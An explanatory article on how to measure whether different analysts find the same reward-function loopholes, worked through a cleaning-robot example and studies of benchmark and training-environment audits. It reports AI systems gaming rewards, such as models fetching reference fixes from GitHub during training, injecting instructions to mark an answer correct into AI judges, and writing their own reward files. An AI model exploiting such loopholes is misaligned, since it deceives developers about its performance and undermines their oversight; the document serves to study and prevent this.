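# Inter-analyst agreement in identifying reward specification failures

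## Reward loopholes and the lists analysts make of them

Inter-analyst agreement is the degree to which several analysts find the same loopholes when they search the same reward function. A reward function is the rule that scores an AI system's behaviour in training. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that uses such scores, the system tries something, receives a score, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that scored higher. Some engineers write the rule as a cost function, which is a reward function with the sign reversed. An analyst can be a person, a team or an AI model.

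A reward function is a written substitute for the task its designer has in mind. A loophole, or specification failure, is a way to score well under the reward function without doing what the designer intended. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls exploiting such a loophole "reward hacking". Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) call much the same behaviour "specification gaming" in their work *Specification gaming*, and compare it to a student who copies another student's homework because good homework earns a reward.

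Cleaning robots are the stock example. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagined one that is rewarded for an office free of messes, and pointed out that it might disable its own vision or cover the messes with something opaque. They also described a robot that knocks over a vase because that route is faster. They treated this as a separate problem, a "negative side effect", because the robot has not gamed anything and the objective leaves vases out. For someone checking a reward function, the two cases are equivalent, since in both the score stays high while the designer's purpose fails.

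Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea a mathematical form. They compare a proxy reward, which the designer wrote down, with a true reward, which captures what the designer wants. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and J(π) is the total reward it earns on average. The two rewards form a hackable pair if there are policies π and π′ such that

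J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) while J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

A change from π to π′ then raises the score and makes the outcome worse. Suppose a house has an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1 when clean. If the proxy gives a point for the attic alone, a robot that cleans only the attic scores 1 and a robot that cleans the other two rooms scores 0, although the true values are 1 and 2. If the proxy gives a point each for the attic and bedroom and ignores the kitchen, no such reversal exists. But Skalse and colleagues prove that once policies may choose between actions at random, every pair of reward functions is hackable unless one of them is constant or both rank all policies alike. Almost any reward function therefore has some loophole, and a designer needs to know which ones it has and how much each matters. The definition is also strict, as its inventors concede, because a single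 such pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, however unlikely training is to move from one to the other.

### Why designers search before training

Training exposes loopholes, but only after the system has learned to use them. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes training language models that work together as an organisation across 147 environments, each a set of tasks with a program that grades them. The developers audited the environments before launch but still merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during the run. Some fixes repaired broken tasks, but many closed loopholes; 60 environments had returned the reference answer to the model in some form. Closing one loophole often led models to exploit another. After the developers removed the correct repairs from the version history of one set of coding tasks, a later audit found that models had fetched the code from GitHub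 instead in 24 of 66 sessions. Those sessions averaged a score of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest. The report also cites earlier research in which models that learned such tricks in coding environments later showed broader misbehaviour, including sabotage.

Analysts can start by auditing the reward function itself. Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *HERALD*, examined a reward for AI agents that search a set of documents and answer with citations. The reward was a weighted sum that added points for a good answer and for evidence, and deducted them for searches, invalid actions and several kinds of suspicious behaviour. They took recorded answers, changed one feature of each, and checked whether the score fell. Deleting the searches lowered it on all 593 questions, and so did citing a document that does not exist. But when they swapped in a citation to a real document that the agent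 had never retrieved, and picked the best of up to eight such edits, the altered answer scored at least as well as the original in 6.66% of cases. Strengthening one deduction aimed at this kind of citation brought the figure to zero. A larger set of deductions left it at 3.37%, because swapping the citation could also remove a penalty that the original answer had incurred. A designer who knows exactly what the loophole is may therefore do better than one who knows only that loopholes exist and adds many penalties.

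### Listing loopholes and judging runs

The term "reward-hacking audit" can mean either of two tasks. In one, an analyst studies the reward function and lists the ways a system could abuse it. In the other, a reviewer looks at the record of a single run and decides whether the system cheated.

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, examined both the tests and the recorded attempts in software repair, where a program's tests supply the reward. He first had an AI model write patches meant to pass the tests without solving the problem. In 11 of 49 tasks, the tests accepted a patch that behaved differently from the reference fix. He then took 873 attempts from another model's training data, all of which had passed their tests. In 169 of them, the patch gave a different result from the reference fix on a case described in the bug report, and a reviewing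 model judged 60 of those to be wrong fixes. The 60 can't be calculated from the 11, or the reverse, because the 11 are tasks and the 60 are attempts.

One reason is that a loophole can go unused. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied language models used as judges of another model's mathematics. Some of these judges accept a lone "{" as a correct answer. The researchers planted 14 such tricks, at varying low rates, in the material that prepared a model for training, then trained it against the judges. The model came to exploit a trick in only 12 of their 36 main runs. In each of those 12, it first exploited the trick with the highest product of how often the model produced it at the start and how often the judge accepted it. Three of the 36 runs used the most vulnerable judge and a model without the planted tricks, and no exploitation appeared in 300 training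 steps. A reviewer who read only those three runs would have had nothing to report, even though the judge still had its flaws.

Reviewing runs can also produce errors. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) acknowledges that its method, which checks runs after the fact, has an error rate that an environment with a built-in, detectable trap avoids.

For measuring agreement, reviewing runs and listing loopholes differ mostly in format. Reviewers of runs all answer the same question about the same cases, so anyone can count the cases where their answers match. Analysts who list loopholes have no common set of cases, because each chooses what to write down and in how much detail.

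### Methods that structure the search

An analyst can look for loopholes by reading the reward function and thinking freely. A structured enumeration method replaces some of that freedom with a fixed procedure that prompts the analyst to look for each kind of failure in each place. Three of the best-known methods come from safety engineering, where analysts use them to find hazards in plants and machines. Applying them to a reward function relies on a fairly close analogy, which a small example can illustrate. Suppose a cleaning robot earns +1 for each item it drops in the bin, loses 0.01 per second, and loses 5 for each collision that its bumper registers. The reward for one item offsets the penalty for 100 seconds of running, and one registered collision cancels the reward for five items.

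In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, the analyst combines each quantity that matters in the system with each of a short list of guide words: no, more, less, as well as, part of, reverse, other than, early, late, before, after. The method dates from the process industries of the 1970s, and its current international standard is IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016). *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016) gives an example from a chemical plant, where "flow" with "reverse" yields product running backwards through the pipe. For the cleaning robot, "items into the bin" with "reverse" yields items coming out of the bin, and the analyst then asks what happens to the score. For one operation of a walking aid, helping a patient to stand up, Guiochet combined nine conditions with six guide words, which gave 54 possible deviations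 to consider. The procedure is systematic, but he remarks that analysts may interpret the same guide word differently.

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst considers how each component can fail and what would follow. Stuck valves and short circuits are typical entries, according to Diemert and Weber (2023) in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*. The robot's reward function depends on an item counter, a clock and a bumper. One failure mode is a stuck bumper switch, which would let the robot collide with things without penalty. Diemert and Weber object that methods of this kind overlook accidents in which every component works but the components interact badly. An example is a robot that drops the same can in the bin ten times while its counter works correctly.

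System-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, was a response to that objection. Its inventor, Nancy Leveson, treated safety as a matter of control. The analyst names the losses to prevent, draws a diagram of what controls what, looks for unsafe control actions (commands that lead to a hazard in a particular context), and works out how each could come about. In *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2020) sets out the search in a table with a column for each way a command can be unsafe: not giving it causes a hazard, giving it causes a hazard, it comes too early, too late or out of order, or it stops too soon or goes on too long. For example, giving a cleaning robot the command "Drop the item in the bin" causes a loss when the item is somebody's phone. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to reinforcement learning and tried it on a delivery drone. Their version comes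 closest to an audit of a reward function, because the hazards it finds lead to changes in the reward, such as a penalty for touching down too fast. However, it starts from an agent that has already been through initial training.

A checklist gives the analyst questions based on past failures. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) compiled one for benchmarks, the test environments that measure what AI agents can do. A benchmark's grading script does the job of a reward function, so its flaws are the closest analogue to reward specification failures. The team reviewed reported cases of cheating and sorted the causes into eight classes of flaw.

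| Class | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| V1 Isolation failure | Agent and grader share an environment | A file that the agent adds to its code makes every test report a pass |
| V2 Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the solutions | 5,000 questions with their answers sit in a public repository |
| V3 Remote code execution | The grader runs text that the agent supplies | An answer in square brackets goes straight to Python's eval() |
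| V4 Judge prompt injection | The agent's answer can pass for instructions to an AI judge | An answer tells the judge to mark it correct |
| V5 Weak string matching | The grader only looks for certain words | One answer with every number from 0 to 999 matches many tasks |
| V6 Evaluation logic gaps | The grader checks something other than success | A submission that crashes the grader does not count as a failure |
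| V7 Trusting untrusted output | The score comes from something the agent can alter | The agent writes the reward file itself |
| V8 Excessive permissions | The agent has powers the task does not need | The agent can control the host machine's containers |

From these classes they derived 30 yes-or-no questions in seven groups: isolation, input handling, robustness of the AI judge, scoring, evaluation logic, permissions, and adversarial testing. One question requires the designer to run an agent that returns only empty responses. If the agent scores above zero on a task, that task has a class V6 flaw. The equivalent check for the robot is to ask what it would score by doing nothing. If the time penalty stops when the robot is off, a robot that switches itself off immediately scores zero, which is higher than the score of any robot that collects less than one item per 100 seconds.

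Wang and colleagues also gave the classes to an AI coding agent, BenchJack, which reported 219 distinct flaws in ten well-known benchmarks. Not all of these flaws are loopholes on their own. For example, internet access that a task does not need doesn't help an agent cheat if no useful information is online, though it may help when combined with another flaw.

### Reliability, coverage and validity

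Each entry in an analyst's list is a finding, and a finding that turns out not to be a real loophole is a false positive. In Rajan's audit, the attacking model passed the tests on 14 tasks, but on three of them it did so only with the correct fix. Those three were false positives, and would have been counted as hackable without a comparison against the reference fix. Similarly, an analyst might report that a robot can escape the time penalty by switching itself off. This is a false positive if the training software keeps the clock running after the robot shuts down.

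The validity of a list is the share of its findings that are real loopholes, and its coverage is the share of the real loopholes that it contains. Say a reward function has ten loopholes and an analyst hands in six findings, five of them real. The list has a validity of 5/6 and a coverage of 5/10. An analyst can check validity by checking each finding, but calculating coverage requires the total number of real loopholes, which nobody knows outside of artificial examples. Guiochet notes that no single technique for identifying hazards finds them all.

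Reliability is a property of a method, not of any one list. It is the extent to which different analysts, using the same method on the same reward function, produce the same list. A method can be perfectly reliable without finding any real loophole, as when two analysts each list only one finding and it is the same false positive.

A detection table is the usual way to compare several lists. It has one row per distinct loophole and one column per analyst, with a mark wherever an analyst found a loophole. Suppose analysts P, Q and R search a coding environment with loopholes like those in *Avalon-M1*.

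| Loophole | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can read the hidden tests | x | x | |
| The version history contains the correct fix | x | | x |
| The agent can download the fix from GitHub | | | x |

Each column of the table shows what one analyst found, and each row shows how many analysts found a particular loophole. P and Q found one loophole in common, P and R found another, and Q and R found none. Any loophole that all three missed is absent from the table.

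### Two lists for one robot

Two analysts separately examine a cleaning robot's reward function, which gives +1 per item dropped in the bin, −0.01 per second, and −5 per collision the bumper registers. Analyst A reports five findings.

- A1: It tips out the bin and collects the same litter again.
- A2: It wedges the bumper so that nothing registers.
- A3: It bins keys and phones.
- A4: It knocks a vase over with its arm, which the bumper misses.
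- A5: It tears one sheet of paper into many pieces.

Analyst B hands in four.

- B1: The counter never checks whether an item was already paid for.
- B2: Damage done without touching the bumper costs nothing.
- B3: It switches itself off to stop the time penalty.
- B4: Valuables count as litter.

To measure how far A and B agree, we could put these nine findings in a detection table with a column for each analyst and a row for each loophole. But we must first decide which entries describe the same loophole, because that determines how many rows the table needs and how to fill them in.

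## When two descriptions name the same loophole

Analyst A wrote that the robot tips out the bin and collects the same litter again (A1). Analyst B wrote that the counter never checks whether it has already given reward for an item (B1). The fault in B1 makes the behavior in A1 worth doing. Whether the two entries belong in one row of a detection table depends on the matching rule, the stated test for counting two findings as the same loophole.

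A rule for matching two descriptions of a loophole can compare the behaviour, the cause, the repair, the consequence or the category. The choice affects how much two analysts appear to agree, if agreement means the number of loopholes both listed divided by the number of distinct loopholes either listed.

### Five tests on the robot lists

Comparing behaviour gives the fewest matches. Under this test, two findings are the same if the robot does the same thing in both. A3 (the robot bins keys and phones) matches B4 (valuables count as litter), because the only way to exploit B4 is to bin valuables. B1 and B2 have no match because each covers more than one behaviour. A robot could exploit B1 by tipping out the bin or by repeatedly dipping one can past the counter. B2 (damage done without touching the bumper carries no penalty) covers both the vase in A4 and a table leg scraped by a wheel. That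 leaves one shared loophole out of eight, or 12.5%.

Comparing root causes adds two more matches. Tipping out the bin earns reward because the counter has no memory, so A1 matches B1. Damaging the vase brings no penalty because the bumper covers only part of the robot, so A4 matches B2. Together with A3 and B4, that makes three shared loopholes out of six, or 50%. But these causes can be traced further back. At the next level, A1, A3, A5, B1 and B4 all arise because the robot is rewarded for objects that pass the counter, whether or not the floor gets cleaner. A2, A4 and B2 arise because the penalty depends on the bumper's signal, not on the damage itself. Only B3 has no match, so agreement rises to two out of three. One level further back, all nine findings have the same cause: the designer scored sensor readings instead of a clean and undamaged office. Agreement is then 100%, and the test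 gives no reason to stop at one level rather than another.

The fix test compares repairs, which are more definite than causes. Two findings match if one repair removes both. A counter that recognises items it has already rewarded removes A1 and B1, a counter that ignores belongings removes A3 and B4, and a bumper that covers the whole robot removes A4 and B2. After these repairs, the robot can still wedge the bumper (A2), tear up paper (A5) and switch itself off (B3), so the result is again three out of six.

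If loopholes are compared by their consequences, the two analysts appear to agree completely. The owner can lose property (A3, B4), suffer breakages (A2, A4, B2) or get little cleaning done (A1, A5, B1, B3), and each group has entries from both lists. But A never thought of the robot switching itself off. Comparing consequences would also merge loopholes that need separate repairs, such as the version history and GitHub, which were both routes to the correct fix in *Avalon-M1*.

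The last test sorts findings into categories. With four categories (counting, undetected damage, misclassified items and shutdown), A and B share the first three, so agreement is 75%. Agreement drops to 50% with Wang and colleagues' eight classes of benchmark flaws. A2 falls under V7, because the robot can alter the bumper that feeds the score. The other eight findings fit best under V6, a grader that checks something other than success, so only V6 appears on both lists.

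| Test | Findings that merge | Shared / distinct | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit behaviour | A3+B4 | 1 / 8 | 12.5% |
| Immediate cause | A1+B1, A3+B4, A4+B2 | 3 / 6 | 50% |
| Cause one step back | A1+A3+A5+B1+B4, A2+A4+B2 | 2 / 3 | 67% |
| Fix | A1+B1, A3+B4, A4+B2 | 3 / 6 | 50% |
| Category (four categories) | A1+A5+B1, A2+A4+B2, A3+B4 | 3 / 4 | 75% |
| Consequence | A1+A5+B1+B3, A2+A4+B2, A3+B4 | 3 / 3 | 100% |

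Usability researchers, who list the difficulties people have with a piece of software, also have to decide whether two short texts describe the same problem. Hornbæk and Frøkjær (2008), in *Comparison of techniques for matching of usability problem descriptions*, had 52 novice evaluators match the same set of problem descriptions. Each used one of four techniques, which included comparing the solutions to the problems and setting priorities on behalf of the software's owner. The technique affected both how many matches they made and which descriptions they matched. The size of the effect may not carry over to reward functions, because the evaluators were novices and the problems came from watching users.

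### Counting by repairs

After long experience counting vulnerabilities by category, software security moved to counting them by repair. The CVE Program gives an identification number to each publicly known software vulnerability, and it used to sort the vulnerabilities in a report by type to decide how many numbers the report needed. Two vulnerabilities of the same type in the same version of a product shared a number. HSSEDI's *Suggestions for Simplifying the Common Vulnerability and Exposures (CVE) Counting Method* (2016), written for the US Department of Homeland Security, objected that "type" could mean the cause, the impact or the form of attack, and that security specialists had never agreed on which. It proposed a separate number for each vulnerability that developers could fix independently, and estimated that this would cut processing time by about 10%.

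The CVE Program adopted the idea. Its *CVE Counting Rules* (2018) explain that a separate fix only has to be possible; the vendor may still repair several vulnerabilities at once. The current *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) add that conditions which cause a vulnerability only in combination count as one vulnerability. Their example is a buffer overflow (a program writing past the end of its allotted memory) that occurs only after a number grows too large for its storage. A1 and B1 are related in a similar way, since tipping out the bin earns nothing unless the counter also fails to recognise old litter.

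Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, turned the idea into two instructions for an AI auditor. Their tool, BenchGuard, has a language model compare a benchmark task's instruction, reference solution, grading script and software environment and list the defects. Before returning the list, the model applies a one-fix test to avoid listing the symptoms of a single fault separately. If repairing one defect would make another finding disappear, the model reports the two as one defect. It also applies a split test to each finding, so that a vague entry doesn't cover several faults: "Could concern A be fixed while concern B still remains?" If so, the model reports A and B separately.

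The split test can change the number of issues an auditor is scored against. Experts had revised 17 of the 50 bioinformatics tasks in one of the benchmarks that Tu and colleagues audited. The split test divided these 17 revisions into 24 issues, because three tasks had two issues each and two tasks had three. One question, for example, did not specify the flexibility of a fitted curve, the meaning of "frequency ratio" or the software to use. An auditor that notices only the missing software has found one of that question's three issues. If the whole revision counted as one item, the auditor would get either full credit or none.

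### Which repair?

Suppose the robot's designer installs a camera and deducts points for any damage it records. This removes A4 and B2, and it makes A2 irrelevant because wedging the bumper no longer hides anything. Under the one-fix test, A2, A4 and B2 now count as one loophole, so A and B share three of five loopholes, or 60%. With the larger bumper they shared 50%, even though their descriptions were the same.

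The split test gives a different answer for A2 and A4. Since the larger bumper would remove A4 and leave A2, they are separate. A little notation makes the conflict clearer. Let F(x) be the set of all repairs that would remove finding x. Then, if every conceivable repair is allowed,

- the one-fix test merges x and y when F(x) and F(y) have at least one repair in common;
- the split test keeps x and y apart unless F(x) = F(y).

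Taken literally, the one-fix test merges too much, because a designer could remove everything on both lists by replacing the reward function with a better one. The split test, also taken literally, merges nothing here, so agreement would be zero out of nine. A lid on the bin stops the robot from tipping it out (A1) but not from dipping a can past the counter (B1). A counter that recognises keys and phones fixes A3 but still gives reward for jewellery (B4). Extending the bumper only to the arm protects the vase (A4) but not the table leg (B2). A workable rule therefore has to limit which repairs count.

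*Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) treats two crashes as the same bug if one suitably small fix stops both. Fuzz testing means feeding a program large numbers of generated inputs until some of them crash it, and one bug may cause thousands of crashes. The researchers collected 57,142 inputs that crashed an old version of a program called cxxfilt, ran each one on 812 versions of its code, and noted which change to the code stopped which crash. One change contained a batch of improvements, so they divided it into five separate fixes. In the end, nine fixes accounted for nearly all the crashes.

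Automatic shortcuts greatly overcounted the nine bugs. Developers often count a crash as new if it takes a new path through the program, and that method gave a total of 57,044. Comparing the last three function calls before each crash gave 595, but it also merged different bugs, since about 16% of its groups contained crashes from more than one. Surface features in a list of loopholes can likewise separate descriptions that one repair would cover and group descriptions that need different repairs. Two descriptions that both mention the bumper may therefore need one repair or two.

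The cxxfilt study could look up real fixes because years of development had followed the old version, but an analyst who audits a reward function before training has to imagine them, and can usually imagine more than one. Murphy-Hill, Zimmermann and colleagues point out in *The Design Space of Bug Fixes and How Developers Navigate It* that engineers may have several ways to fix a bug, and that a change may address the cause or merely cover a symptom. For the robot, a sensible limit might be that a repair may alter one existing term or sensor but not add a new one. This rules out the camera and keeps A2 separate, but it is a convention, and another team could reasonably allow the camera.

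A further difficulty appears when more than two findings are involved. If A1 is the same as A5, and A5 is the same as A3, then A1 ought to be the same as A3. Mathematicians call a relation with this property transitive, and sameness by fix can lack it. Imagine two repairs:

- The robot earns points for the net weight of rubbish in the bin at the end of its shift. This removes A1 and A5, because neither tipping out litter nor tearing paper adds weight. Keys and phones still count, so A3 remains.
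- The robot earns points only for whole items on an approved list, such as cans, cups and full sheets of paper. This removes A5 and A3, because scraps and phones are not on the list. A can that the robot has tipped out is still a can, so A1 remains.

A1 matches A5 under the first repair, and A5 matches A3 under the second, but neither repair removes both A1 and A3. Someone who fills in the detection table by following matches from one finding to the next would put all three in one row. Listing the repairs and assigning each finding to exactly one of them is safer. Two findings then match if they have the same assigned repair, and this relation is always transitive. However, someone has to choose between the two repairs for A5.

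### General findings and partial matches

Even with a settled list of repairs, analysts write at different levels of detail. *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* compared the risks found in the same healthcare process by SWIFT, a structured "what if" discussion, and HFMEA, a healthcare version of failure mode and effects analysis. Where SWIFT had produced one risk, "Patient is unaware of invite", HFMEA had produced two, a failed invitation from the hospital and a failed invitation in the community. The researchers recorded one shared risk for SWIFT and two for HFMEA. Both entries are defensible, but the number of shared findings depends on whose list is counted, so anyone using a formula that takes a single number has to decide which number to use.

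Capra (2006), in *Usability Problem Description and the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing*, found this far more often. She had 44 evaluators watch the same recording of people using a website, and three judges matched the evaluators' descriptions to a master list of 41 problems. Of the 378 descriptions she classified, only 151 covered a single problem that the evaluator described nowhere else. Another 126 covered one problem that the same evaluator also raised in other descriptions, and 101 covered several problems at once. People who list loopholes may split or combine them more or less often than usability evaluators do with problems, but pairing each entry on one list with at most one entry on the other would lose a lot of information.

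Some pairs overlap without either one containing the other or meaning quite the same. The two raters in the hazard study found that a plain yes or no did not suit such cases and added a category for partial matches. Tu and colleagues use three verdicts from the start. An AI judge receives one BenchGuard finding and one issue from the experts' revisions, and answers:

- aligned, if a single fix resolves both;
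- partial, if the finding points to the right area but misses the exact issue;
- unrelated, if the problems are different.

When the choice between aligned and partial is unclear, the judge must choose aligned if the root cause is the same. When the choice between partial and unrelated is unclear, it must choose partial. Both defaults raise measured agreement. The CVE Program also has defaults for unclear cases. It assigns one number if it is unclear whether two issues have independent fixes, but separate numbers if it is unclear whether two products contain the same faulty code.

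If the repair is the larger bumper, the robot lists have three aligned pairs: A1–B1, A3–B4 and A4–B2. Two other pairs match partially. A5 and B1 both concern what the counter rewards, and A2 and B2 both concern damage that carries no penalty. B3 is unrelated to anything on A's list. B's list therefore has exact counterparts for three of A's five findings and at least partial counterparts for all five. A's list has exact counterparts for three of B's four findings and no counterpart for the fourth. Counting partial matches makes B's list look complete, even though B never mentioned torn paper or a wedged bumper.

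In BenchGuard's results, which model comes first depends on whether partial matches count. Of the 24 issues from the experts' revisions, Claude Opus 4.6 found 13 exactly and Gemini 3.0 Flash found 11. When partial matches count, Gemini leads with 23 to Opus's 19. Gemini also returned 114 findings across the 50 tasks, compared with Opus's 66, which gave it more chances of a partial match. Counting partial matches may therefore reward longer lists of findings as well as insight, so a comparison of analysts should give both counts. Exact verdicts, however, vary more with the choice of judge.

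### Choosing a rule for a purpose

No test is right for every use. In another study of usability problems, Hornbæk and Frøkjær went further and suggested treating matching as a way to make sense of the problems, without assuming that a correct matching exists. That goes too far if it means any matching will do, because people match lists for a purpose, and some rules serve that purpose badly.

A designer who wants to repair a reward function should match by fix, using the repair she plans to make, so that each row of the table corresponds to one piece of work. This can shorten the table considerably. When Tu and colleagues reviewed the BenchGuard findings that matched none of the experts' revisions, they reduced 24 apparently serious inconsistencies to five possible defects. The original descriptions are still worth keeping. If the designer installs the camera and deletes A2 and A4 as duplicates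 of B2, she may never check whether the camera can see behind the sofa, where the robot's arm could still break things.

Ranking loopholes by risk requires a narrower rule that gives each exploit its own row. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, how likely a model was to learn an exploit depended on how often it already produced the exploit and how often the judge accepted it. A merged entry has no single value for either. For example, a robot may well drop a phone in the bin by accident during training but is unlikely to start tearing paper neatly into pieces. A merged entry may also have no single severity. Capra found 24 descriptions that bundled several problems under one severe rating, and she could not tell whether every problem was severe, only one, or only the combination. She counted them all as severe, which she notes credits evaluators with more of the real problems but also with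 more false ones. Merging in a group can make severity ratings even less reliable. *Problems of consolidating usability problems* (2008) reports that novice evaluators who merged their lists together gave way to each other too easily, which reduced the number of problems and inflated the severity ratings. Once the exploits have separate ratings, the designer can still group them by consequence to see how much property is at stake.

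Comparing structured enumeration methods requires a matching rule that favours neither method. The exploit test is a poor choice because failure mode and effects analysis starts from faulty components and tends to produce entries like B1, while an analyst who imagines the robot's behaviour tends to produce entries like A1. The exploit test would count them as disagreeing even when they had found the same loophole. Matching by checklist categories can instead produce false agreement, because two analysts who used that checklist would match whenever they answered the same question, even with different loopholes in mind. The best available choice is probably to apply the split test to every entry first, so that both lists have the same level of detail, and then use the fix test with a limit on the size of a repair. This is still only a convention, so the published result should state the limit.

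Whatever the purpose, the analysts should settle the rule before anyone sees the lists. The nine robot findings can yield any figure from 0% to 100% depending on the rule, and a researcher who hopes to show that a method is reliable could find a reasonable argument for a high one. Even an honest reader who sees A2 next to B2 will start to think of repairs that cover both, and will think of the camera because the two entries are side by side. A written rule should specify what the test compares, how large a repair may be, how to count general findings and partial matches, and what to do in unclear cases.

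Cases that the rule doesn't cover will still come up. The CVE Program lets the organisations that issue its numbers decide what "independently fixable" means, but forbids them to apply a changed rule to numbers they have already issued. A public catalogue needs that stability because people refer to the numbers for years. If the rule changes partway through a study of agreement, however, the researchers have to match all the lists again under the new version and publish the figures from both versions. Otherwise, part of the measured disagreement may come from the change of rule.

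## Matching the lists and checking the matches

After the analysts agree on a matching rule, a person or program applies it to their lists. This matcher can make a false match, which joins findings about different loopholes and raises measured agreement, or a missed match, which leaves two descriptions of the same loophole separate and lowers it. Researchers have tested matchers mainly on peer reviews, usability reports and software audits, so error rates may differ for reward functions, but the steps for matching and checking should need little change.

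To show every step, the robot example needs a third analyst. Suppose C examines the same reward function and hands in two entries.

- C1: It bins torn paper and people's belongings, and earns points for both.
- C2: The bumper is a poor way to detect damage.

### Preparing the entries

The matcher first splits each entry into single concerns. C1 becomes C1a (torn paper) and C1b (belongings), because a counter that ignored belongings would still reward torn paper. C2 may also contain several concerns, but C doesn't say what they are. The matcher can ask her, provided she hasn't yet seen the other lists.

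Splitting needs its own check because it sets the length of each list. Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, had a language model split reviews of scientific papers into separate concerns. It extracted a median of 36 concerns from a GPT-5 review and 11 from a human review. The GPT-5 reviews were much longer, so some gap is expected, but a model that split GPT-5's prose more finely than human prose would widen it. One check is to compare the extracted concerns with the original text. Two people did this for 639 pieces of feedback in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), a thesis that compared AI and human feedback on papers. They noted which comments the model had missed and which it had wrongly extracted or split.

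The matcher then copies each concern into the same five fields. Here are three of the entries about the bumper:

| Field | A4 | B2 | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward term | −5 per registered collision | −5 per registered collision | −5 per registered collision |
| Trigger | A vase within reach of the arm | Contact away from the bumper | Not stated |
| Behaviour | Knocks the vase over | Causes damage | Not stated |
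| Why it scores | The bumper misses the arm | Only bumper contact costs points | The bumper detects damage poorly |
| Repair | A bumper that covers the whole robot | A bumper that covers the whole robot | Unclear |

The matcher should leave the gaps in C2 unfilled. If she has just read A4, she will be tempted to write "the arm" under C2's trigger, which would make the two entries look like a match. For the same reason, she should choose each repair from the agreed list before comparing any entries.

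She should also work on shuffled, unnamed entries while someone else keeps the key. If she knew that two lists came from the same guide words, she might expect them to agree. The fixed fields help here too, since they remove most of an analyst's writing style. In the BenchGuard study, Tu and colleagues gave the AI judge each finding's confidence score along with its text. It is better to leave such scores out, because an auditor's confidence has no bearing on whether two descriptions name the same fault.

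### From pairs to groups

Lists of five, four and three entries make 5×4 + 5×3 + 4×3 = 47 pairs between lists. A person can judge 47 pairs in an afternoon, but ten analysts with 20 entries each would produce 18,000, so a quick filter can be used to propose candidate pairs. In the smaller example, comparing only entries about the same reward term leaves 21 of the 47 pairs and loses no real matches. On other lists the filter might discard real matches, so the person judging the candidates should also judge a random sample of the discarded pairs.

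A pair can pass the filter and still not be a match. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) splits each point in a peer review into its target (the part of the paper it concerns), the criticism and the evidence. It counts two points as similar only if they share both target and criticism. Three AI reviewers together covered 83.0% of the human reviewers' points when a shared target was enough, but 46.3% when the criticism also had to be the same. For a reward function, the target is the reward term and the criticism is the reason the behaviour scores. A2 and A4 share a target, the collision penalty, but their criticisms differ, since one is about a wedged bumper and the other about a bumper that doesn't reach the arm.

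For each candidate pair, the matcher records a verdict and a one-sentence reason that refers to the fields. She then decides how many partners an entry can have. In one-to-one matching, each entry pairs with at most one entry from another list. In many-to-one matching, several entries on one list can share a partner on the other. The choice makes little difference when everyone writes at the same level of detail, but here C2 could pair with A2, A4 or both. The table shows the number of loopholes that A and C share as a fraction of the distinct loopholes that either listed.

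| Treatment of C2 | Shared / distinct | Agreement of A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Matches nothing and keeps its own row | 2 / 6 | 33% |
| Pairs with A4 only (one-to-one) | 3 / 5 | 60% |
| Joins A2 and A4 in a single row | 3 / 4 | 75% |
| Earns credit for both A2 and A4 | 4 / 5 | 80% |

One vague sentence can therefore more than double the agreement between two analysts. Researchers who match peer reviews handle vagueness differently. *Review Arcade* (2026) instructs its AI judge to refuse a match when a human reviewer identified a specific technical flaw and the AI reviewer made only a generic complaint. *PaperCritic* (2026) has its judge record how closely two points are related and, separately, whether one is broader than, narrower than or as specific as the other. The judge has to assess this by the scope of the criticism, not by its length, since a long entry can still be vague. Recording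 the scope is more useful for a study of agreement, because researchers can then calculate agreement with and without the broad matches.

Accepted pairs must next be turned into rows of the detection table. Following chains of matches is especially risky when an entry is vague. If the matcher has accepted the vague entry C2 as a match for both A2 and A4, a chain puts A2 and A4 in the same row, although they need separate repairs. It also raises the agreement between A and B from 50% to 60%, although neither wrote the vague entry, because putting A2, A4 and B2 in one row means their lists share three of five loopholes instead of three of six.

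Chains like this are easy to detect because every pair in a sound group is a match, so the matcher rechecks any group containing a pair she rejected. Here, she had rejected the match between A2 and B2. She then groups the specific entries by their assigned repairs. C2 fits no single repair, so she leaves it out of the grouping and counts it afterwards as the written rule prescribes.

Finally, a second matcher repeats the work from the original texts, including the splitting, without seeing the first matcher's decisions. The two then compare results and discuss the differences, but they should keep both original sets of verdicts so that others can see how much the agreed version depended on who did the matching.

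### Human matchers

A team led by two careful people may not be a safe standard for everyone else. In the larger of their two 2008 studies of matching, Hornbæk and Frøkjær had 50 novice evaluators run usability tests and then match the resulting problems, first individually and then in teams. Ten specialists in human–computer interaction matched the same problems independently. Agreement between evaluators was about 40%. The evaluators appeared to differ by about the same amount (the "evaluator effect") whether the individuals, the teams or the specialists did the matching, but the three groups fundamentally disagreed about which problems were the same.

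The robot lists show how these results can both be true. Suppose one matcher pairs A1–B1, A3–B4 and A4–B2. Another pairs A5–B1 (both concern what the counter rewards), A2–B2 (both concern damage without a penalty) and A1–B4 (both concern things that shouldn't count as new litter). Each reports that A and B agree on three of six loopholes, or 50%, but the two matchers have no match in common. A reader who saw only the percentages would think they confirmed each other.

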